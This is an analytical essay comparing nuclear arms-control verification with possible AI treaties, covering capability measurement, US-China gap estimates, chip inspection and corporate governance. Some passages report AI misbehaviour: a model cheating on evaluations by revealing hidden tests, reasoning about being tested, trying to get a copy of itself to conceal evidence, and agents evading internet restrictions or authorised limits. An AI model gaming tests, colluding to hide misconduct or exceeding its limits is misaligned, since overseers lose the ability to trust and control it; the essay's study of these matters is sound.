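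In 1976 the CIA invited a group of outside experts, known as Team B, to reassess its data on Soviet nuclear forces. The group, led by the historian Richard Pipes, accused the agency of underestimating Soviet ambitions. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the influential view, prominent in Team B's report, that the Soviet Union was modernising its missiles to be able to disarm the United States in a first strike. Podvig doubts that even this ability would have brought Moscow much political benefit, because the attack would have been so uncertain and American forces could still have retaliated. Team B and its critics examined much the same missiles and disagreed mainly about why the Soviet Union was building them.

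The SALT II figures could support opposite conclusions. Someone worried about land-based missiles could point to the Soviet lead in launchers, 1,398 to 1,054, while someone who cared more about weapons that would survive an attack could point to the American lead in submarine launchers with MIRVs, 496 to 128. The counts gave both governments a common description of the balance, but they did not show who was ahead or what either side intended. They still removed one source of fear, because by 1979 nobody could plausibly claim that the Soviet Union was hiding several hundred silos.

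### After New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, improved on START by counting the warheads actually on each deployed missile instead of an assigned number, though every bomber still counted as one warhead. Each country could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but both sides suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the limits.

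The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries that the US arsenal might be too small, given China's nuclear build-up. It doubts that an arrangement designed for two superpowers could be adapted for three.

Satellites can still photograph silos, bomber bases and submarines in port, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Since 2014 the United States has put only one warhead on each Minuteman III, although the missile was built for three. The United States could add more without building new silos, and Russian inspectors no longer have the right to look under the nose cone. The treaty's promises not to hide weapons or interfere with satellites have also lapsed.

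China never accepted such limits or inspections. In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite photographs found that it was building about 300 new missile silos in its northern deserts. Anyone can now count the silos, but the photographs do not reliably show how many contain missiles. Perry World House notes that it is still unclear why China is expanding its nuclear forces.

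## Why AI capability is hard to count

A treaty that limited how capable AI systems may be would need a measure that both governments could apply with the same result, as the superpowers did when they counted warheads. Four things made warhead counts usable, and a measure of AI would need them too:

1. *A stable unit.* Officials could compare a launcher counted in 1972 with one counted in 1979.
2. *Observation by the rival.* Each government could check the main figures with its own satellites, and later with inspectors.
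3. *Resistance to manipulation.* A government could not easily change the count without changing its forces.
4. *A known link to harm.* Both sides knew roughly what a given number of warheads would do to a country.

The nuclear counts never met these four requirements perfectly, as the arguments over throw-weight and the Backfire bomber showed, but measures of AI capability have trouble with every one of them.

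### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which METR (2026) used in June to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It does not measure how long the model can keep working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a ten-hour horizon might need only minutes for a task that takes people ten hours.

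Hours of human work look like a stable unit, but Sol's result depended on how METR treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its trial answers to reveal the tests that would mark them. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
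|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The ratio of 270 to 11.3 is about 24, or 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier results suggested, the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate as much as about 18 months of progress would. The middle row is even less certain, with a range from 13 hours, which is less than two working days, to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

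More than one rule is reasonable. An agent that steals the answers has not shown that it can do the task. But breaking into the marking system also takes skill, and a government worried about hacking might care more about that skill. In a treaty that capped time horizons, METR's usual rule would reward cheating, because a model that cheated often would score lower than an equally capable model that did not.

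In the end METR relied on judgement. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. That may well be right, but a government would find it hard to accept such a judgement from its rival.

In November METR released a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did much worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but a horizon based on the new tasks may not mean quite the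 same thing as one based on the old tasks.

### The set-up of a test

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 on a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra's score depended on the "harness", the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carried forward only the notes Astra wrote, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, and the 99.9% run cost about $7,000 less than the 62.7% run.

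ARC Prize publishes both scores because a common harness is fairer for comparing companies, while a company's own harness shows what its model can do with tools designed for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained that the Standard harness made Sol look weak. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its conversations.

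The higher score would matter more for a treaty, since a government would presumably use the best set-up it had. But nobody knows in advance what the best set-up is, and the model's owner can improve the set-up after the test without changing the model. A test score is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of what the model can do than to a count.

Questions from public tests can also leak into the data companies use to train models, which makes the tests less reliable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used public coding test, the model scored 74%, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private coding test that CAISI had built, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. The two tests cover different kinds of work, so leaked questions may not explain all of the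 wider gap on the private test. CAISI also notes that its scores on the public test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and computing budget.

Some models also recognise that they are in a test. START inspectors could assume that a missile would be the same the day after an inspection, but a model might behave differently once the test is over. METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, and OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this. If recorded misbehaviour fell sharply in future models, they might be behaving better, but METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it thinks a test before release could not settle the matter.

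### What a rival can observe

Even a perfect test would be of limited use to a government that could not run it on its rival's best models. METR had unusually good access to Sol, but it had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. OpenAI's review did not change any of METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with many passages blacked out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow progress down. Mowshowitz also relays the point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones.

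Washington can observe more than Beijing in one respect, because many leading Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it had rented. CAISI and its British counterpart also tested American models with their safeguards switched off, access that American companies are unlikely to offer Chinese officials. But private Chinese models are as hard for Washington to observe as OpenAI's are for Beijing.

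### From scores to harm

High scores are an imperfect guide to what AI can do in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal records from OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter research tasks than METR's trend predicts. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable detail. By contrast, METR's study of Anthropic found that AI might have roughly doubled the pace of progress there.

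Tests of computer attacks come closer to measuring harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an exercise called The Last Ones, in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

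The simulated network has no defenders, and setting off alarms doesn't count against the model. Completing the exercise is good evidence that a model can break into a small, badly protected company if somebody gives it initial access, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same to a power grid or a military network. No rule converts completed steps into real damage the way the cube-root rule converts a bomb's yield into a blast radius.

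### How far behind China is

These problems affect the comparison that matters most to Washington and Beijing, the one between American and Chinese AI. Because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, researchers often use the gap between open-weight and private models as a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. They measure it in months, by finding how much earlier a private model that performs about as well came out.

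Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag of six to seven months for computer attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at computer attacks and found that the gap, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier.

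| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, computer attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, computer attacks | 6 to 7 months |
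| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all fields | About 8 months |

The widest disagreement is over DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own tests put it about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one that was eight months old. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public. *How far behind are open models* also found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But CAISI is part of the US government, so Beijing would have obvious reasons to distrust it.

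CAISI's answer also depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and gives five fields equal weight. On its scale, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving, V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance. The two models were almost level in mathematics, and both scored 96% on one competition, but in computer attacks GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. A treaty based on such an index would invite arguments over the weights, much like the earlier ones over throw-weight and accuracy.

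Epoch's index has wide margins of error. It scores GPT-5.5 at 158 (range 155 to 166) and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released the same week, at 152 (range 148 to 159), so the two ranges overlap. A gap in points also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. Epoch's average gap of four months equaled 8 points, but OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

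News coverage exaggerates these differences. In July Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Five days later the British and American institutes reported that the model was well behind at computer attacks. In October The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a test called LiveBench. Those scores also mean that the Chinese model gave about 14% more wrong answers.

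The Chinese state press picked up the smaller figure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described the gap of about 3% as the lowest on record. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared an American score of 65 with a Chinese score of 47 on a different index, and suggested that the lag might reach nine months. American companies had released stronger models since then, but the index's method had also changed.

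The choice of how to score Sol's cheating made a difference of 18 months in METR's results, twice even the nine-month figure. An American official could find a measure of the lead to support either the claim that a pause would be safe or the claim that it would be reckless.

Counting chips can give a misleading measure of AI capability. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but the American lead in capability at about six months.

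### The case for counting chips

The great advantage of chips over test scores is that they are physical objects. Companies train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Satellite images can show the buildings and their power and cooling equipment. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a count could start at their factories. A treaty might therefore limit or monitor compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, without first settling how to measure intelligence.

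Baker makes the most careful case for this, and he treats inspections of civilian nuclear material as a closer precedent than missile counts. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of their nuclear material. International inspectors check the accounts, measure samples and watch the declared sites. They rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. For AI, states would declare their data centres and advanced chips, and inspectors would look for missing chips, undeclared sites and signs of tampering.

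Counting chips would not show how a developer was using them, since the same chip can run a model that answers customers' questions or train a dangerous one. Baker therefore builds on a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, under which chips would keep occasional records of the model in training. Inspectors could check those records against the developer's account without having to see all its secrets.

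Baker uses nuclear comparisons to answer three likely objections to such a system. Companies and governments would worry about secrecy, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They would also worry about expense, but his rough calculations suggest that inspections limited to large data centres would cost no more than nuclear inspections. AI has no tradition of inspection, but nuclear inspection developed gradually, with inspectors starting at research reactors and only later gaining access to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

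His optimism depends on states first developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips, and setting up a limited system that they could expand quickly. But nuclear inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments strengthened the inspection system only after discovering these failures.

In 2025 Baker and several colleagues extended the argument to six largely independent kinds of check, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. A state trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. Many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined opponent, so the proposal is better evidence that verification is possible than that states could start it soon.

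Counting chips also does not remove the need to measure capability. Baker gives the example of a rule requiring developers to stop training a model once an objective test shows that it has reached a certain level of skill at computer attacks. Inspectors might confirm that a developer had declared all its chips and still disagree about whether the model had reached that level.

### Compute and plutonium

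Supporters of chip inspections often compare compute with fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a nuclear weapon. Both are scarce and expensive and have peaceful uses. But inspectors know roughly how much plutonium is dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. A skilled designer might manage with less, but the figure rests on physics that does not change.

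Compute has no such natural threshold, because better methods let developers get more from each chip. Epoch AI estimates the number of arithmetic operations that went into training various models, given here in trillions of trillions:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
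| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Suppose governments had agreed in 2023 to inspect every model that took more than 10 trillion trillion operations to train. Their rule would have covered GPT-4 but missed Kimi K2.5, a far more capable model that took less than a third as much compute to train. Baker foresaw this problem and suggested lowering the threshold as methods improved. But each reduction would mean inspecting more companies, and governments could not choose the right threshold without knowing about improvements that companies keep secret.

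The Chinese figures may also leave out part of the real cost. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and so gets some of the benefit of the compute used to train the stronger model. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress. If the accusation is right, inspectors who counted every chip in China could still underestimate what its companies could build.

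Chips are also easier to move than missile silos. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. That estimate is nearly as vague as the early guesses about Soviet missiles. Companies can also use chips in other countries without moving them. Tom's Hardware describes it as an open secret that Chinese firms have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. A counting rule would have to assign these chips to the country where they are located, the country whose company owns them, or the country whose company uses them.

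Still, chips matter. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai delayed new models after losing access to advanced chips. A state training a frontier model in secret would have to obtain, power and cool a great many chips, and the more it used, the more likely spies would be to find out.

A model is much harder to control once it exists. Inspectors can notice when plutonium is stolen because the owner has less of it, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. AISI warns that users can remove a published model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and that the developer can never withdraw the model. Running a model also takes far less compute than training it. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attacks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

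A model several months behind the best can still do damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A limit on data centres would not have prevented this, but it could make it harder to run hundreds of thousands of agents at once or to train the next model, the activities that most worry people who fear loss of control.

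## State arsenals and private developers

The US and Soviet governments owned every launcher that the SALT negotiators counted. But companies own almost all frontier AI models and most of the chips that run them, so Washington and Beijing would be negotiating over technology they mostly do not own.

American leaders chose to put the bomb under state ownership. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, made the government the sole owner of plutonium and enriched uranium, and of nearly all the plants that produced them. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories. It needed the president's consent each year to make bombs. Information about bomb design was secret from the moment anyone wrote it down, even if the writer had never worked for the government. Congress let companies own nuclear power stations from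 1954 and their fuel from 1964, but it never let them own warheads.

The Soviet Union had no private industry to exclude. From 1953, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the entire nuclear weapons program, from the uranium mines to the closed cities where scientists designed warheads. Those cities did not appear on public maps.

A leader in either country could therefore restrain the weapon by giving an order. Eisenhower and Khrushchev stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. When Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in 1985, no company could sue him or move its test site abroad. Each government was also responsible for everyone on its territory who had a bomb, though not for other countries. France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

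Because states owned the arsenals, leaders also heard about the danger from their own agencies. They could order those agencies to share files and check each other's work, as the CIA checked the Air Force's forecasts during the missile gap.

### Interested advice about the bomb

Public employees and contractors could still benefit from how they described the threat. The University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, and companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran production plants. In his farewell address in January 1961, Eisenhower warned of the influence of a "military-industrial complex".

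In June 1957 Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, two physicists from Livermore, told President Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would give them bombs with almost no fallout. Nobody ever built an entirely clean bomb, but the claim made Eisenhower less eager for a test ban, which would have deprived Livermore of much of its work.

Two years later Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that relied heavily on Air Force money, calculated that a country could hide a nuclear test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which would make the shock about 300 times weaker. Opponents of a ban seized on this as a sign that the Soviet Union could cheat. The effect was real, even though the calculation looked suspiciously convenient, but Latter had overestimated it. In 1966 American scientists exploded a small device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that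 the shock was about 70 times weaker.

### What only the companies know

At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, several participants complained that Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project hides the fact that the government is not the main builder of AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024) reported in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

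AI companies have the best evidence of what their models do, because they keep the training records and the results of failed tests, and decide which incidents to investigate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also do much of the safety testing. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, requiring developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Trump set up a voluntary system in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before public release. Examining models at that stage may help prevent misuse, but it could come too late for a model that escapes during training.

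Even with full access, officials might struggle to interpret what they saw. Participants at the Federation's meeting said policymakers often know too little about current models to write precise rules, and developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave there.

It is also harder for one government to convince another when private companies hold the evidence. When Kennedy's officials described the effects of hydrogen bombs, Soviet officials knew the American government had tested many. A Chinese official who hears an American warning about runaway AI agents may reasonably wonder whether Washington has examined the evidence or is repeating what a company told it.

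### The suspicion of marketing

The companies that warn about AI also sell it. A developer that calls its next model dangerously capable is also telling investors and customers that the model is very capable. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of AI that used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twelve times. Quartz wrote that the essay read partly as a "positioning statement".

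Warnings can also lead to rules that favor large companies. If every developer has to pay for auditors, lawyers and secure buildings, a company with billions of dollars in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up may not survive. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat". He is also investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, so his distrust of their motives doesn't mean he thinks their products are harmless.

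Defenders of the companies reply that the companies have accepted losses that no marketing campaign would require. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent got around restrictions on internet access in September, the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

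These pauses are better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but they followed incidents that had exposed the companies to investigation and possibly to lawsuits, so a company that cared only about its liabilities might have done the same. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, between two of its pauses. The shelved release is stronger evidence, because customers could go to a competitor instead.

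On 12 September Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match it. Slowing down would be a much greater sacrifice, and Amodei made that conditional on others. An insincere company would set the same condition as a sincere one caught in a race. Competitors who agree to limit their output may break American antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's help to slow down together.

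Some employees have risked their own money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away. The claim that warnings about AI are marketing explains his conduct poorly, and it does not explain why academics such as Bengio, who have no AI product to sell, give similar warnings.

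A person's sincerity or self-interest does not settle whether a claim is true, and Latter was largely right despite having an interest. His critics did not have to judge his motives, because the government could explode a device in a cavity and measure the shock. The equivalent for AI would be government examiners with access to unreleased models.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

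American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

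On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. He also pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a security risk and essential to national security. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also labelled the company a supply chain risk.

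In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon was still seeking a contract immediately after announcing the ban. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under another law by two votes to one. The majority held that whether this law applied depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation.

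Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that the law before her required a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the law before the appeals court required one too. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

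The government clearly had the power to punish Anthropic. The company told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Hegseth used the label instead of the Defense Production Act, so nobody learned whether he could have forced the company to change its terms. The case also gives little indication of whether a president could order a company to stop training a model, which an agreement with China might require and existing law may not allow.

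In this dispute, Anthropic wanted to keep limits on the use of AI, and the government wanted to remove them. A private developer can refuse work that a state laboratory would have to do. But Anthropic's limits were fragile because they existed only in a contract, and the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. One company's refusal will not restrain a government that can buy a similar model elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

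### The White House accord and state laws

Seven months after calling Anthropic a threat to national security, Trump invited it to sign a safety agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House accord of 29 September as voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to four layers of oversight:

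1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. These dates come from a White House statement reported by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

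Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. According to Business Standard, it does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different examinations. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court might one day use the accord to decide whether a developer was negligent. This could make companies more careful, but none of the four layers requires them to slow down, and Beijing would have little reason to treat the accord as an American promise.

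Some states have passed binding laws. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Compulsory audits have been harder to enact. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models. State laws can give state officials evidence of danger, but those officials do not negotiate with China. The laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

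### Beijing and its companies

The Chinese government can give companies orders more easily. In November 2020 regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. State bodies have a say in how subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba are run through small stakes known as "golden shares". A 2017 law requires organisations to help with intelligence work. In 2025 regulators told technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips that the companies wanted.

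These powers would help Beijing to enforce an agreement, but officials may not know what to look for. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. The government has used its powers mainly to control political content and money, and to reduce dependence on American technology. Officials who are good at finding forbidden political content may be no better than American officials at recognising a model that is about to escape.

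An order from Beijing can also be private and easy to reverse. Washington might see a Chinese company stop training without knowing whether the company had obeyed an order, run out of chips or moved the work elsewhere.

### Few developers and many users

Private ownership makes restraint harder but not impossible. The White House accord needed only six companies, and only a handful of Chinese companies are near the frontier. Governments have enforced promises on much larger industries. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its members to declare private plants that handle certain chemicals and to open them to international inspectors. American chemical manufacturers supported the convention, though supporting it was easier because they earned almost nothing from nerve gas.

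Klyman and Piliero suggest another precedent, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give a government a reason to watch its own developers, because it would have to answer to other countries for an escaped agent. But a government cannot easily supervise everyone who uses an open-weight model, since it may not know who they are.

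Private individuals have spread nuclear technology too. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that sold designs and parts for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya reportedly paid tens of millions of dollars, but had not built a working enrichment plant when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. By contrast, someone who downloads an AI model has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it.

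Open-weight models do the most damage to an agreement on misuse, because a single gang with a good enough model can carry out an attack. They matter less for an agreement on training more capable systems, since most people who download a model can't afford the chips to build a much better one. The agreement would still have to cover the companies that publish the leading open-weight models. If these companies are six months behind the frontier and keep up their pace while the leaders pause for a year, then halfway through the pause anyone could download a model about as capable as the leaders' latest. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing them, and the companies would lose one of their main ways of winning users from American competitors with more chips.

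## The cost of limiting a commercially valuable technology

A government that gives up a warhead loses no sales or tax revenue, and it saves the cost of building and guarding the weapon. Saving money is an old motive for arms control. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) names the wish to avoid a costly naval race as a primary motive for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and aircraft carriers.

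Nuclear limits saved little money, because nuclear weapons were already cheap compared with large armies. Eisenhower relied on them partly to hold down military spending. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost about $95 billion a year over the next decade, or roughly 0.3% of national output. The ABM Treaty probably saved the most, since defending the whole United States against missiles would have cost tens of billions of dollars. Even small savings counted in favour of an agreement. Limiting AI, by contrast, would cost money from the first day, before anyone could show that it had prevented any harm.

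### What a limit would put at risk

Until autumn 2026, outsiders knew AI companies' revenue mainly from leaks and "run rates", which often multiply one month's revenue by 12. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* relayed one such figure. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) later put the run rate at about $50 billion and explained that investors had calculated the higher figure with Anthropic's accounting methods.

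Anthropic had to publish accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's latest quarterly results. OpenAI is still private, and the quarterly revenue figure in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) comes from an unnamed person. The table also includes investment plans reported by Tom's Hardware and a survey result cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

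| Measure | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, which a prospectus must include in audited form |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | From its prospectus; quarterly results are normally unaudited |
| OpenAI's revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unaudited and unpublished |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | About $725 billion | Company plans from the spring; two companies have since raised theirs |
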